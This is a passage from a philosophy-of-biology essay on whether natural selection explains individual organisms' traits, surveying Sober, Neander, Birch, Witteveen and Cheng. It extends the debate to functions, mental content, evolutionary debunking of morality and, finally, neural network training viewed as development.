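| **Parents have the pale gene** | M never exists | M exists and is pale | M exists and is pale |

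Witteveen denies that this is overdetermination. He says that "M is not pale" could mean either that M exists and is dark or that M does not exist. If it means that M is dark, the parents' gene is the only cause, because predators do not turn moths dark. If it means that M does not exist, the pale gene would have to be enough to prevent M from existing, and the last column shows that it isn't.

But "M is not pale" could also mean that there is no pale M, either because M is dark or because M does not exist. As with the leaves and the strike, each cause is then enough by itself, whether it is the parents having the dark gene or the predators catching pale moths. So on this reading Birch is right about overdetermination.

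Witteveen's other argument is better. The question was why M is dark rather than pale, given that M exists, so situations without M don't matter. In every situation where M exists, its colour matches its parents' gene, so the moths give us no reason to think the rule makes parents' genes irrelevant.

Witteveen seems to recognise that the blocked journey still counts against the general rule, so he adds a clause to the rule about selection. Selection for A helps to explain why an organism has A rather than B only if the organism would have existed with B if selection had favoured B and no independent cause had made the organism exist with A. He finds that selection still fails this condition. If selection had favoured pale moths, M would not have existed as a pale moth, because its dark parents would either have died childless or had the same dark offspring.

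A supporter of Birch could object that Witteveen has left the parents' dark gene in place, although it corresponds to the leaves on the line. Just as we have to imagine the line clear to see whether the strike matters, we should imagine that the parents have the pale gene to see whether selection matters. In the bottom row of the table, M exists and is pale if predators catch dark moths or if there are no predators, and M does not exist if predators catch pale moths. Changing the predators therefore affects whether M exists, but not whether M is pale or dark.

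We could therefore say that a cause is relevant to a contrast if, in some circumstances, changing that cause alone would change the outcome from one side of the contrast to the other. The strike passes this test because it decides whether the traveller gets to Paris when the line is clear. The leaves also pass when the drivers are working, and the parents' gene passes when there are no predators. Selection fails the test, at least when it acts only on the parents, before M exists. Birch has a good objection to the rule that Sober's defenders use, but fixing the rule does not help the Positive View.

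### Strevens's procedure

Birch proposes a different replacement, from Michael Strevens's book *Depth* (2008). To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we describe how the actual outcome came about, and then the most plausible way the other outcome could have come about, changing the facts only where we have to. The facts we have to change are the "switching events", and they explain the contrast if they also played a part in the actual outcome.

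Strevens asks why the killers of Rasputin, the Russian mystic, drowned him rather than throwing him into a volcano. A story in which he dies in a volcano must include a volcano nearby, and it leaves out the river. So the explanation is that there was a river nearby and no volcano. The procedure also works for the blocked journey. In the most plausible story in which the traveller reaches Paris, the line is clear and the drivers are working, so the leaves and the strike are both switching events.

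Birch applies this to a population of organisms that each have one parent and two genes. One gene comes in versions A and a, the other in versions B and b, so the possible genotypes are AB, Ab, aB and ab. The first organism is AB. Mutations produce some Ab and aB organisms, but selection eliminates them, and three generations later every organism is AB, including one that Birch calls O6. Why is O6 AB rather than ab?

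For O6 to be ab, both genes would have had to mutate among its ancestors. But Ab and aB organisms do badly in these conditions, so an ancestor with only one of the mutations would probably have died without offspring, and O6 would not have existed. So in the most plausible scenario in which O6 is ab, selection is different too. Birch concludes that selection is one of the switching events and helps to explain why O6 is AB rather than ab.

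He thinks this happens whenever nearly everyone has the actual trait and the alternative could only have evolved through intermediate forms that selection would have eliminated. His examples include why an insect looks like a stick rather than a leaf and why a bat has fur rather than feathers. He thinks it applies especially to why an organism is adapted to one environment rather than another, since an environment selects against mutations that make organisms less suited to it.

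One weak point in Birch's account is the phrase "most plausible". We could suppose that O6's ancestor was Ab and survived by luck, instead of changing the conditions for the whole population. If one Ab organism in three survives, this is a much smaller change to history than a new environment, and selection is no longer a switching event. If only one in a million survives, Birch's change of environment may be more plausible. So on his account, whether selection explains O6's genotype depends on how poorly the intermediate forms survived, and on how we compare surviving by luck with a change of environment.

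Witteveen objects that the question assumes O6 exists, so a switching event has to make a difference to whether O6 is AB or ab. The mutations make this difference, while the change in selection only allows the ab version of O6 to be born. Witteveen therefore thinks that Strevens's procedure, applied correctly, supports the Negative View.

Strevens's four steps, as Birch and Witteveen quote them, do not include this extra condition, so Birch has followed them as written. But there is a good reason to add it. Suppose we ask why Sam, a child in Sober's classroom, can read rather than not. If we hold fixed that he is in the room, the most plausible story in which he can't read has no entrance test, so the test counts as a switching event. Yet the test does not explain why Sam can read. The story removes the test only because Sam would not otherwise be in the room if he couldn't read, and Birch's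 story changes selection for the same kind of reason. Birch could reply that Sam would still exist outside the room, whereas O6 would not exist at all. That difference is real, but it doesn't give selection any influence over O6's genes.

Another way to defend Birch is to say that selection affects the odds even if we consider only cases in which the organism exists. Suppose M has a single parent, which has a 1-in-100 chance of being born with a new mutation for pale colouring. Moths of the colour that predators can see survive to breed one time in ten, and the others nine times in ten. Imagine running the history 1,000 times under each kind of predator.

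If predators see pale moths more easily, 891 of the 990 dark parents breed and one of the ten pale ones does, so M exists in 892 histories and is pale in one. If predators see dark moths more easily, 99 dark parents and nine pale ones breed, so M exists in 108 histories and is pale in nine. Given that M exists, the chance that it is pale is about 1 in 900 in the first case and 1 in 12 in the second. Razeto-Barry and Frick claim that, given that an individual exists, selection generally makes no difference to the odds that it has a trait. This is therefore strictly true only if we also take the parents' genes as given.

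But the odds change only because different predators exclude different histories from the calculation. In any history where M would exist with either kind of predator, it would have the same colour with both. The entrance test works the same way. A child in the room is much more likely to be able to read if there was a test, but no child learned to read by taking it. Anyone who accepts Sober's verdict about the children should say the same about the moth.

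### What each side can claim

Witteveen rejects the suggestion that selection is part of an "inclusive" explanation of O6's traits, in which selection and inheritance together explain something that neither explains alone. If the inclusive explanation consists of one answer about why O6 exists and another about why, given that it exists, it is AB, then defenders of the Negative View accept both answers. If it is a single answer to a single question, he thinks the question makes no sense, because it asks why O6 exists while taking its existence for granted.

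The second half of this dilemma is too quick, because we can ask why there is an organism O6 with genotype AB, rather than no such organism, without taking its existence for granted. This is Cheng's question about the whole fact, and selection is part of the answer. Defenders of the Positive View can say so, as long as they don't present it as an answer to Sober.

Many people also state the Negative View too broadly. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* (2025), for example, includes the claim that Darwinian explanations account for facts about populations rather than individuals, and that this follows logically from their variational form. But Sober himself allowed that selection explains why particular organisms survive and how many offspring they have.

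Birch worries that if the Negative View is true, nobody can explain why an individual is so well suited to its surroundings. Someone could know exactly how a chameleon grows its sticky tongue and gripping claws, he says, and still be amazed when it climbs out of the egg, goes up a tree and catches an insect. Walsh suggests that plasticity, a growing organism's ability to adjust to its conditions, is part of the explanation. Birch is not convinced, because human babies are at least as plastic, yet a baby left in the same place would not become good at catching flies.

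The Negative View can explain more of this than Birch allows. Chameleons whose tongues and claws were less useful left fewer descendants, so almost any chameleon that hatches now will be able to climb and catch insects. This general fact is probably what amazes most people who watch one. A particular chameleon has a sticky tongue rather than a dry one because of its parents' genes and its growth in the egg.

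Brian McLoone, who defends a version of the Negative View, thought that Birch had changed the rules of the debate by using "explanation" in a new sense. Witteveen rightly finds this criticism unfair, since a better account of explanation would be a good reason to change the rules. Cheng reports that McLoone (2022), in *Natural Selection's Explanatory Scope*, agreed with Witteveen that Birch's defence of the Positive View fails, and Cheng agrees.

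They disagree, however, about whether Sober's original claim holds for every trait. Witteveen thinks it does, because he counts any effect of selection on an individual's growth as part of development. McLoone argued in 2013, according to his abstract on PhilArchive, that the claim is sometimes false, and he proposed a narrower one, that selection among the organisms of a lineage cannot explain why a particular member has one version of a gene rather than another. Cheng thinks even the narrower claim is sometimes false, because selection can also act on other organisms, or on genes, in ways that change an existing individual.

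## Cases where selection elsewhere changes a living individual

In Sober's tree, Matthen's mating example and Birch's moths, selection acts on an individual's parents before the individual exists. Critics of the Negative View therefore have to argue either that the same individual could have had other parents, or that Sober's side uses the wrong standard of explanation. They need neither argument if selection can affect an organism that is already alive.

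Helgeson's restatement of Sober's argument allows for such cases. He wrote that a change in selection could alter an organism's genes only by changing which of its ancestors survived and bred, "barring horizontal gene transfer", the passing of genes between organisms that are not parent and offspring. He also considered only genetic traits, to avoid complications about development. Cheng looks for counterexamples in the areas Helgeson set aside. He accepts Sober's question, including its "rather than", and describes three situations in which he thinks selection is the answer.

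### An animal and its bacteria

A symbiont is an organism that lives in close association with another, as gut bacteria do with their host. Cheng imagines an animal that acquires a symbiont after birth. The symbiont species has two competing types, B1 and B2. Animals with B1 develop trait P1, and those with B2 develop P2. B1 has won the competition, so this animal acquired B1 and developed P1. If conditions had favoured B2 strongly enough, B1 would probably have died out, and the animal would have acquired B2 and developed P2. So selection among the symbionts helps to explain why the animal has P1 rather than P2.

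Whether this would have been the same animal depends on when the two histories diverge. If they had diverged a thousand years before its birth, its ancestors would also have had B2 and P2. P2 might have affected which of them survived or mated, so this animal might never have been born. The example would then be no better than Sober's tree.

A small change to the example avoids the problem. Suppose a calf swallows equal numbers of B1 and B2 bacteria, and its feed lets B1 leave twice as many descendants as B2 in each generation. After ten generations there are 1,024 B1 for every B2. A feed that favoured B2 to the same degree would reverse the ratio. The two histories are identical until the first feed, when the calf is already alive, so the continuity of its life makes it the same calf in both.

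This explanation is a chain, but it lacks the fault Helgeson found in Neander's. Selection explains why the gut contains mostly B1 rather than mostly B2, and that explains why the calf has P1 rather than P2. Both steps compare B1 with B2, so we can combine them. Sober could hardly object to the first step, because it explains the make-up of a population.

According to Cheng, Lewens accepted in 2001 that selection can help explain why an individual has a trait if the trait depends on more than genes and selection maintains the environment the trait needs. For example, a caterpillar might be bitter because it eats bitter leaves, and the leaves might be bitter because grazing animals ate all the sweeter plants. The same caterpillar would have been sweet if the plants had been sweet.

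Lewens therefore restated the Negative View in terms of an organism's genotype, the set of genes it has. In his version, selection does not affect whether an individual has the genotype that codes for a trait, and so cannot explain why it has that genotype. The calf and the caterpillar have the same genes in both histories, so they are not counterexamples to it.

But the restatement gives up a good deal, because Sober and Neander were arguing about thumbs and long necks, not only about the genes for them. Many traits depend partly on surroundings, as the number of facets in a fruit fly's eye depends on temperature. Lewens's version leaves open that selection explains why an individual has such a trait. This may matter little for thumbs, which develop in almost any human surroundings. It matters more for traits like adult weight, which depends on how much food there is, and therefore on how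 many rivals survive to eat it.

### A gene from another species

A counterexample to Lewens's version must be a case in which selection changes the genes of an organism that already exists. Cheng finds one in bacteria. They reproduce by dividing, but many can also receive genes from a neighbour through direct contact, a process called conjugation. In his example, a bacterium has a trait because it received the gene for it from a bacterium of another species. None of its own ancestors had the gene, but selection had preserved it for many generations in the donor species. If selection in the donor species had worked strongly against the gene, no donor would have had it to pass on, and the recipient would have had neither the gene nor the trait.

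Different predators changed the odds that a moth was pale only by changing which histories contained the moth. Gene transfer between species is different. Suppose the two species live apart until the recipient touches one member of the donor species, and a carrier passes on the gene one time in ten. If selection has kept the gene in 90 per cent of the donor species, the recipient gets it in 90 histories out of 1,000. If selection has reduced the gene to 1 per cent, the recipient gets it in only one, though the recipient still exists in all 1,000.

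The recipient would probably have lacked the gene in any case, because most contacts fail to pass it on. This doesn't rule out selection as an explanation of why the recipient has it. Helgeson allows that it may be enough if lacking the gene would have been more probable without selection, and here the chance rises from 91 to 99.9 per cent.

McLoone had restated the Negative View in terms of alleles, the different versions of a gene. Cheng reports that an anonymous reviewer of McLoone's 2013 paper raised gene transfer as an objection, and that McLoone made two replies. One was that the Negative View presupposes origin essentialism, so a bacterium that had not received the gene would have been a different bacterium. Cheng finds this far-fetched because the gene is a small and marginal part of the bacterium's genome. He points out that when a virus inserts some of its genes into *E. coli*,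 we don't call the virus a parent of the bacterium.

An even simpler objection is that the recipient did exist without the gene until contact. McLoone could reply that contact destroyed one bacterium and created another, but then no bacterium could ever acquire a gene. Origin essentialism does not require this reply, since the recipient has the same parent in both histories.

McLoone's other reply was that gene transfer is a rare exception. Cheng answers that it is fairly common among microbes. Franklin-Hall (2010), in *Trashing Life's Tree*, describes genomic evidence that organisms receive genes from various sources, sometimes from other species. This is particularly true of prokaryotes, which are single-celled organisms without a nucleus, such as bacteria. As a result, different parts of one genome can have different family histories, and some biologists have declared the simple tree of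 life obsolete.

However, genomic evidence does not show how often an individual bacterium acquires a gene by contact. A gene that entered a lineage once, a million generations ago, may now be in every member, although none received it from a neighbour. McLoone could therefore be right that most individual bacteria inherited all their genes from their parent cell.

But the recipient's daughter cells, which inherit the gene when it divides, are also a problem for him. If the recipient could live without the gene, it would still have divided had it never received it, and its daughters would have lacked the gene. Sober's defenders count such daughters as the same individuals in both cases when they say that inheritance explains why organism 4 has G. By the same reasoning, selection in the donor species helps explain why the daughters have the gene. The argument gets weaker with each generation,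 because a useful gene affects which cells survive to divide.

### A mouse with only daughters

Cheng's other example involves selection among genes rather than among organisms. Each of a male mouse's sperm normally carries either an X chromosome, which produces daughters, or a Y chromosome, which produces sons. Cheng imagines a male with a gene on his X chromosome that makes a large molecule. As the sperm form, the molecule prevents any that lack the gene from developing. The Y chromosome does not have the gene, so only sperm with an X survive, and all of the mouse's many offspring are female.

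An ordinary male mouse passes his X chromosome to about half of his offspring, but this one passes it to all of them. Biologists call this meiotic drive, after meiosis, the cell division that produces sperm and eggs. They usually regard it as selection among genes, because a gene can spread this way without helping the animal that carries it. The mouse is invented, but similar things happen in fruit flies.

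Cheng concludes that selection among genes helps to explain why the mouse has only daughters. He doesn't specify the alternative history in which the same mouse has sons, and there are two possibilities. In one, selection worked against the gene among the mouse's ancestors. But the mouse got his X chromosome from his mother, and if the gene had not spread as it did, she, and therefore he, might never have been born. Sober's tree has the same problem.

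In the other, the mouse is born with the gene as before, but a drug in his food stops the molecule from working. About half of his sperm carry a Y, and he has sons as well as daughters. He is clearly the same mouse. The drug has removed the sorting among his sperm, which is selection in the narrow sense.

This version of the example works, but it is the weakest of Cheng's three. Sober already accepted that selection explains how many offspring an individual has, and the sex of the offspring is a similar fact. Cheng counts it as a trait of the mouse, or as part of the mouse's "extended phenotype", the effects of genes beyond the body that carries them. He could have chosen a trait that is more clearly the mouse's own, such as having no ripe sperm with a Y chromosome. But a biologist could explain that trait by describing how sperm develop when the molecule is present, without mentioning selection.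 The example also does not count against Lewens's version, because the mouse has the same genotype with or without the drug.

### Selection among an individual's own ancestors

Defenders of the Negative View can avoid all these counterexamples by claiming only that selection among an individual's own ancestors cannot explain why it has one genetic trait rather than another. The calf's bacteria, the bitter plants and the donor bacterium are not ancestors of the individuals they affect. Helgeson's restatement of Sober's argument supports the narrower claim.

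Selection within a species can also change a living member of that species. Suppose that Nanay's organism, x, had already been born when selection killed her uncle. She gets the food he would have eaten and grows larger than she otherwise would have. She is still the same x, and her uncle was not her ancestor. Bacteria also take up genes from members of their own species. McLoone's claim about selection among "the organisms of a lineage" therefore avoids these counterexamples only if the lineage consists of direct ancestors.

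The restricted Negative View is much less ambitious than Sober's claim about what natural selection can explain, because it covers only one way in which selection works. It also follows almost immediately from origin essentialism. If an individual could not have had other ancestors, then replacing its ancestors cannot give that individual a different trait. The restricted view is still useful, since it covers most of the examples in the dispute. Cheng rejects the Negative View as a universal claim, but he says that it is true in many cases and brings out a real difference between selectional and developmental explanations.

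A defender of the Negative View could try to avoid this restriction by counting any effect of selection on an individual's growth as part of development, which would be a consistent way to classify causes. But Sober's defenders excluded selection because the same individual would not have had the other trait if selection had been different. The calf would have had the other trait, so they would need a new reason to say that selection does not explain why it has P1.

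The most important difference between Cheng's cases and Sober's is whether selection influences the individual before or after it begins to exist. Before that point, selection usually determines which individuals there will be, so we have to ask whether two possible offspring are the same individual. Afterwards, the individual exists with or without that influence, and we can ask how it would otherwise have turned out, as we can ask how many facets a fly would have had in a cooler bottle. The recipient's daughters are unusual because the influence reaches them through a parent that selection changed but did not replace.

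### Conditioning

Cheng's examples all involve selection among bacteria or genes. Psychologists have described a similar process among the responses of a single animal. In operant conditioning, an animal's response becomes more frequent when a reward, called a reinforcer, follows it. Food is one example. The psychologist B. F. Skinner regarded this as a form of selection, in which an animal's responses vary and their consequences determine which become common.

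Sober discussed the comparison in 2020 in *Natural Selection, Behavioral Conditioning, and the Problem of the First Instance*, his comments on a paper by the philosopher Terry Smith. The problem in the title is that an animal has to make a response once before anything can reinforce it. According to Cheng, Sober confirmed in these comments that his claim about individuals does not concern whether selection is creative. He can therefore accept any answer to the problem.

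Stahlman and Catania (2020), in *First Instances in Phylogenic and Ontogenic Selection*, also discuss Smith's treatment of Skinner. They argue that if selection during an animal's life does not produce the first instance of a behaviour, then selection requires that first instance, which is not itself an example of selection. This is like de Vries's point that a variant has to exist before a sieve can sort it. Stahlman and Catania add that researchers on conditioning have long studied where new behaviour comes from, so they don't have to leave the question to cognitive psychologists.

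Reinforcement can explain a trait of an animal, whatever caused the animal's first response. Suppose a rat presses two levers equally often, and a researcher begins to give it food whenever it presses the left one. A week later, 90% of its presses are on the left. If the researcher had given it food for pressing the right lever instead, the same rat would mostly have pressed that one. So reinforcement explains why this rat usually presses the left lever rather than the right.

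The rat's presses in the first minute came before it had received any food, so later rewards do not explain why any one of them was on the left rather than the right. The rewards changed the proportion of left presses, just as selection changed the proportion of long-legged wolves. In Lewontin's terms, the rat's set of responses evolves variationally, and the rat itself is transformed as a result. Similarly, no B2 bacterium in the calf's gut turned into a B1, but the calf developed P1 because B1 became common there.

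## What the dispute decides about functions, mental content and moral belief

On the restricted Negative View, selection among your ancestors explains why there are people with thumbs but not why you have thumbs rather than lack them. Philosophers have relied on or attacked this claim in arguments about what organs are for, what thoughts are about and whether evolution undermines morality. Some of these arguments don't need selection to explain anything about an individual, only the claim about populations that Sober accepts.

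### What organs are for

Single-celled protozoa in fresh water constantly take in water because their insides are saltier than their surroundings. A small sac called the contractile vacuole collects the surplus and squeezes it out, which keeps the cell from bursting. Most people would say the vacuole's function is to get rid of water. It also takes up room in the cell, but nobody would call that its function.

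In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright distinguished a trait's function from its other effects with a definition that Godfrey-Smith, in *Functions*, admires for its simplicity. The function of X is Z if "X is there because it does Z" and Z is a result of X's being there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so only pumping is a function. On this definition, stating a trait's function also explains why the trait is there.

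Cummins denied that a part's function explains why an organism has it, and protozoa were one of his examples. He thought that what a vacuole does, like what a heart does, cannot change the genetic plan behind it. If we moved a protozoan to slightly saltier water, where there is less to pump out, its daughters would still grow vacuoles. He also thought that a part's function cannot explain why an organism has that part rather than another that does the same job. Many algae have a stiff wall that keeps them from bursting, so the need to avoid bursting does not explain why a cell has a vacuole rather than a wall.

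For Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the larger system. Expelling water is the vacuole's function because it helps explain the cell's ability to keep a steady volume. This definition doesn't depend on history, so it applies as easily to part of a trained network as to an organ.

Neander and the philosopher Ruth Millikan kept Wright's idea but tied it to natural selection. On their account, a trait's function is whatever it did in the past that led selection to favour it. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, gives the example of black-headed gulls, which quickly remove empty eggshells. The shells' white lining attracts predators, so birds that removed them probably raised more young. The habit's function is therefore to protect the chicks.

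Neander answered Cummins by distinguishing trait types from trait tokens. Protozoa came to have contractile vacuoles because vacuoles had kept earlier cells from bursting, so this effect explains the type directly. It explains the vacuole in a particular cell only indirectly, because that cell inherited the type. The distinction also helps explain how a heart too weak to pump can still have the function of pumping. Such a heart can't be there because it pumps, but it has that function because it is a heart, and hearts spread because they pumped.

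The derivative step is the same as the one from the origin of the thumb to Maria's thumb. If the Negative View is right, the vacuole's function does not explain why this protozoan has a vacuole rather than lacking one. But Neander's account of functions requires only that vacuoles spread because they expelled water, which is a claim about a population. Wright did not intend "is there" to mean "exists at all" in every case. His formula can be about why protozoa have vacuoles, and both sides agree that selection explains that.

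The account has a drawback unrelated to Sober's argument. It implies that the first vacuole to keep a cell from bursting had no function, because there had been no selection for vacuoles yet. Cummins can say that it had one.

### What thoughts are about

The content of a thought is what it is about, such as a papaya. Millikan, Neander and David Papineau, among others, have tried to explain content in evolutionary terms, an approach called teleosemantics. Roughly, as Nanay states the idea, an organism's mental state is about papayas if states of that type indicated papayas and this helped the organism's ancestors to survive. Nanay thinks that if Sober is right, selection cannot explain why anyone's thoughts have their content, so the whole project fails.

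That conclusion seems too strong. Teleosemantics can explain what makes a state about papayas without explaining why you have that state rather than lack it. Similarly, a coin is genuine because an official mint struck it, and a perfect forgery is not, but the coin's origin does not explain why it is in your pocket rather than someone else's. If selection explains why states of a certain type became common among your ancestors, it could settle what your own state of that type is about.

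Dretske raised a harder problem in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He wanted to show that what a belief is about can help explain what an animal does, and he thought this was possible for learned beliefs but not innate ones.

Suppose a researcher sounds a tone whenever pressing a lever will produce food, and a rat learns to press when it hears the tone. The tone puts the rat's brain into a state that now makes it press. The state came to do so because it indicated that food was available. If the signal had been a flash of light, the same rat would have learned to press at the flash. So what the brain state indicated helps to explain why this rat presses at the tone.

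When a moth hears the cries of a hunting bat, a nerve signal indicating that a bat is near makes it dive. The moth did not learn to do this, because its genes connected the nerves before it ever met a bat. Selection explains why there are moths with such nerves, since many moths without them got eaten. But Dretske agreed with Sober that this does not explain why this particular moth has them. So on his view, the fact that the signal indicates a bat does not explain why this moth dives, whereas the rat's history with the tone does explain why the rat presses. Selection may have fixed what the signal is about, but the moth is not acting on a belief that a bat is near.

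In both the moth and the rat, the connection between signal and response depends on what the signal indicated in the past. The moth would still have dived at the same sound if bats had died out the year before it hatched, and the rat would go on pressing at the tone for a while if the researcher stopped providing food. So the persistence of the moth's response doesn't support Dretske's distinction between them. The difference is that the rat was alive while its connection formed. A different signal would have given the same rat a different habit, whereas different predators would have led to the birth of different moths. Dretske therefore needs the Negative View to justify treating learning and evolution differently.

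Neander and Millikan disagreed with Dretske here. Nanay lists Millikan's 1990 article on Dretske's book among the works that support the Positive View, and Neander discussed Dretske in *Dretske's Innate Modesty* (1996). If, as Neander argued, cumulative selection explains why individuals have their complex traits, it helps to explain why this moth's nerves set off a dive. What the signal indicated to earlier moths would then be part of the explanation, much as what the tone indicated is part of the explanation for the rat. Nanay's argument from limited food is another way to reach the same result, though he says only that it leaves open whether an evolutionary account of content can succeed.

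Another objection to Dretske is that his line between learned and innate behaviour looks arbitrary. Suppose one moth learned to dive and another hatched with the habit, and their nerves and dives are exactly alike. It may seem odd that content explains the behaviour of only the one that learned. But two people's identical scars can also have different explanations, if one came from a burn and the other from an operation.

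The claim that selection explains the make-up of a population is enough for only some purposes. Selection explains why the moths in a field dive when they hear bats, and what their nerve signals indicate is part of that explanation. The claim may also be enough for a theory of what the signals are about. But it isn't enough to show that innate content explains why one animal behaves as it does rather than otherwise. If the Negative View is true, Dretske is right that innate content doesn't explain this, at least where the only relevant selection took place among the animal's ancestors.

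### Whether evolution undermines morality

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true, and that their truth does not depend on what anyone thinks. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, names Sharon Street and Richard Joyce as philosophers who have used evolution to argue that if realism is true, our moral beliefs are systematically unjustified. Arguments of this kind are called evolutionary debunking arguments. They usually have three steps:

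1. Natural selection has shaped our moral beliefs.
2. Natural selection would have favoured these beliefs whether or not they were true.
3. So a process that had nothing to do with their truth has shaped our moral beliefs.

The beliefs that one should return favours, avoid incest and care for one's children, mentioned in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, illustrate the second step. People with these beliefs would tend to act on them and so leave more descendants, even if there were no moral facts. Most debunkers think that we inherit dispositions, such as a tendency to feel that a kindness calls for a kindness in return, and that the beliefs develop from these rather than being inherited themselves.

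Joyce compares our position to that of someone who believes that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, then discovers that he believes it only because somebody slipped him a pill that causes the belief. That person should become less confident that Napoleon lost.

Kieran Setiya objected in *Knowing Right from Wrong* (2012) that, unlike the pill, natural selection does not explain why any particular person has the beliefs they have. *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* develops a similar objection at length, using the ambiguity that Walsh had found in statements about lineages. The first step of the argument can mean that selection caused each person to have certain moral beliefs. This would be worrying but is implausible, since the pill changed the mind of someone who already existed and selection did not. The step can also mean that selection explains why the world contains people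 with these beliefs rather than people with others. This is plausible, but then it is hard to see why it should worry any particular person.

Mogensen (2016), in *Do evolutionary debunking arguments rest on a mistake about evolutionary explanations?*, drew a more cautious conclusion. According to *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, he held that debunkers rely on a disputed claim in the philosophy of biology, that selection can explain the traits of individuals. He allowed that their arguments would survive this objection if Neander was right. He also assumed that actual people could not have had different ancestors.

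*The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* denies that Neander could rescue the debunkers. Even on her view, selection explains Maria's beliefs only by explaining which beliefs are common, and this is still quite unlike giving her a pill. The paper applies the same reasoning to arguments about what we would otherwise have believed. Darwin had remarked that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it their duty to kill their brothers. Street uses similar examples. There are two ways to apply Darwin's remark to Maria:

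- If such beliefs had helped people to reproduce, Maria would have had them.
- If such beliefs had helped people to reproduce, then Maria would have had them if she had existed.

Only the first claim suggests that Maria's own beliefs are unreliable. The second would be true even if Maria could never have existed in a world where people lived like bees. To establish the first, debunkers need a reason to think that one of the women in that world would have been Maria, and defenders of the Positive View need the same. The objection is sound, but it applies only to debunking arguments that depend on what the same person would have believed.

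Other debunking arguments need only the claim about populations. For example, if 30 of every 100 thermometers from a factory are accurate and a shop stocks only the accurate ones, you can be almost certain that the one you buy there is accurate. The shop's policy does not explain why your thermometer is accurate rather than inaccurate, just as a reading test does not explain why Sam can read. If you then learn that the shop in fact chooses its stock by the colour of the case, which has nothing to do with accuracy, your confidence should fall from nearly 100 per cent to 30 per cent.

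Mogensen's thesis uses the term "undercutting defeater" for news of this kind, which casts doubt on your grounds for a belief without showing that the belief is false. Schechter's account of debunking in *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief* also fits the shop. He argues that learning where a belief came from can undermine it by ruling out possible explanations of how the belief could have come to fit the facts. If you had supposed that human moral beliefs are generally true because evolution favoured true ones, the second step of the debunking argument rules out your explanation, even if selection explains nothing about you in particular.

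But learning how the shop chooses should lower your confidence only if you had been relying on it to choose in a better way. *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* makes this point with playing cards. One card in 13 is an ace, and if you learn that a card is a heart, the chance that it is an ace is still 1 in 13. Likewise, learning that moral beliefs helped our ancestors to breed should not by itself make the beliefs less likely to be true, provided that their truth really is unrelated to whether they helped. Realists can say that they trust their moral beliefs because people can recognise moral truths, and not because of anything about evolution, just as someone might trust a thermometer because they have already checked it against another one.

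A debunker will ask where our means of checking moral beliefs came from. If we can check them only against other moral beliefs that selection favoured in the same way, they may all share the same fault. Realists might answer that general reasoning provides an independent check. This dispute is about whether we can recognise moral truths at all, and settling whether selection explains Maria's traits would not decide it.

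In *Evolutionary debunking arguments and the explanatory scope of natural selection* (2021), Witteveen argues that the objection about individuals fails against the debunkers, and that it rests on a mistaken view of what selection explains and how this relates to justification. He had defended the Negative View two years earlier, so his defence of the debunkers presumably doesn't rely on agreeing with Neander. If he is right, someone can accept everything Sober says about individuals and still take debunking arguments seriously.

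Another argument that our moral beliefs are unjustified depends on the theory of functions. Proper functionalism holds that a belief is justified only if it comes from a mental mechanism whose function is to produce true beliefs. Mogensen mentions that one could combine this with the view that a trait's function is whatever selection favoured it for. If selection did not favour our moral psychology for its accuracy, then producing true moral beliefs is not its function, and the beliefs it produces are not justified. On Neander's account, a token gets its function from its type, so the only evolutionary claim this argument needs is about how human moral psychology spread. But it also needs both theories to be true, and many philosophers reject proper functionalism.

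In his thesis, Mogensen rejects the usual debunking arguments and proposes one that starts from accidents of descent. Whales have horizontal tail flukes, while the tail fins of fish are vertical. Horizontal flukes are no better for swimming. Whales have them because they descend from land mammals that ran by bending their spines up and down. He argues that our moral outlook reflects similar accidents, and he connects this with what we should do when other people's moral intuitions conflict with ours. An argument from disagreement depends on what other people believe, so it doesn't matter that the people with different intuitions would not have been us.

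Whether merely possible people should count is less clear. *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* points out that if two people work out a 20 per cent tip as £15.23 and £14.89, both may still be fairly good at arithmetic, and each has a reason to check. But if one person thinks that parents should be kind to their children and another thinks that mothers should kill their daughters, they can't both be good at recognising moral truths. A realist would say that the second person is bad at it. The debunker can't assume that the two are equally reliable, because the debunker and the realist are arguing about whether we can recognise moral truths at all.

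## One training run as the development of one network

Dretske's rat was already alive when it learned its habit, and a neural network likewise exists before its training begins. It starts with random weights, which gradient descent then changes step by step. It competes with no other network during the run and leaves no offspring.

An account of the steps that changed the network's weights is a developmental explanation in Sober's sense, because it describes how this network came to have its traits. The loss is more like the marks of a teacher who hears Sam read every day and corrects his mistakes, which helps to explain why Sam can read. It is easily mistaken for a mark in the entrance exam for Sober's classroom, but that exam only kept some children out and didn't change the ones it let in.

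### Sober's argument with a network in place of an organism

We can check this by applying the argument that Birch reconstructs in *The Negative View of Natural Selection* to a network. Suppose network N ends training giving polite answers (trait G) rather than rude ones (trait B).

| Step | Organism 4 | Network N |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Selection for G helps to explain why organism 4 has G rather than B only if it would have had B, had selection favoured B. | A loss that favours G helps to explain why N has G rather than B only if N would have had B, had the loss favoured B. |
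| P1 | Organism 4 could not have had another parent. | N could not have had other starting weights. |
| S2 | Had selection favoured B, organism 3 would have had no offspring, or offspring with the same traits. | Had the loss favoured B, N would not have existed, or would have had G anyway. |
| S3 | So organism 4 would not have had B. | So N would not have had B. |

We can grant P1, since both histories of N begin with the same weights. But S2 is false of the network. The training program sets the starting weights before it first computes the loss, so N exists whatever the loss is. A different loss would move the same weights to different values.

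In the network with one weight, w, changing the loss changes where that same weight ends up. Suppose the right output for the input 2 had been 10 instead of 6. With the same step size of 0.05, the first step would take w from 1 to 2.6 instead of 1.8, the second would take it to 3.56 instead of 2.28, and further steps would bring it close to 5 instead of 3.

So S3 does not follow, and the network meets the condition in S1. Meeting a necessary condition does not prove that the loss explains the trait, but it is hard to see what else an explanation would need, since the two histories differ at the start only in the loss, and changing the loss takes the same network from one trait to the other. Birch's objection that S1 is too strict does not matter here, because the network meets S1 anyway.

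Appealing to "the same network" is also much safer than appealing to "the same giraffe". The difficulty that Helgeson found in evolutionary cases does not arise, because the two histories of N diverge no earlier than the first training step, when N already exists. If the trainers change the loss halfway through a run, the histories also share the first half of the run.

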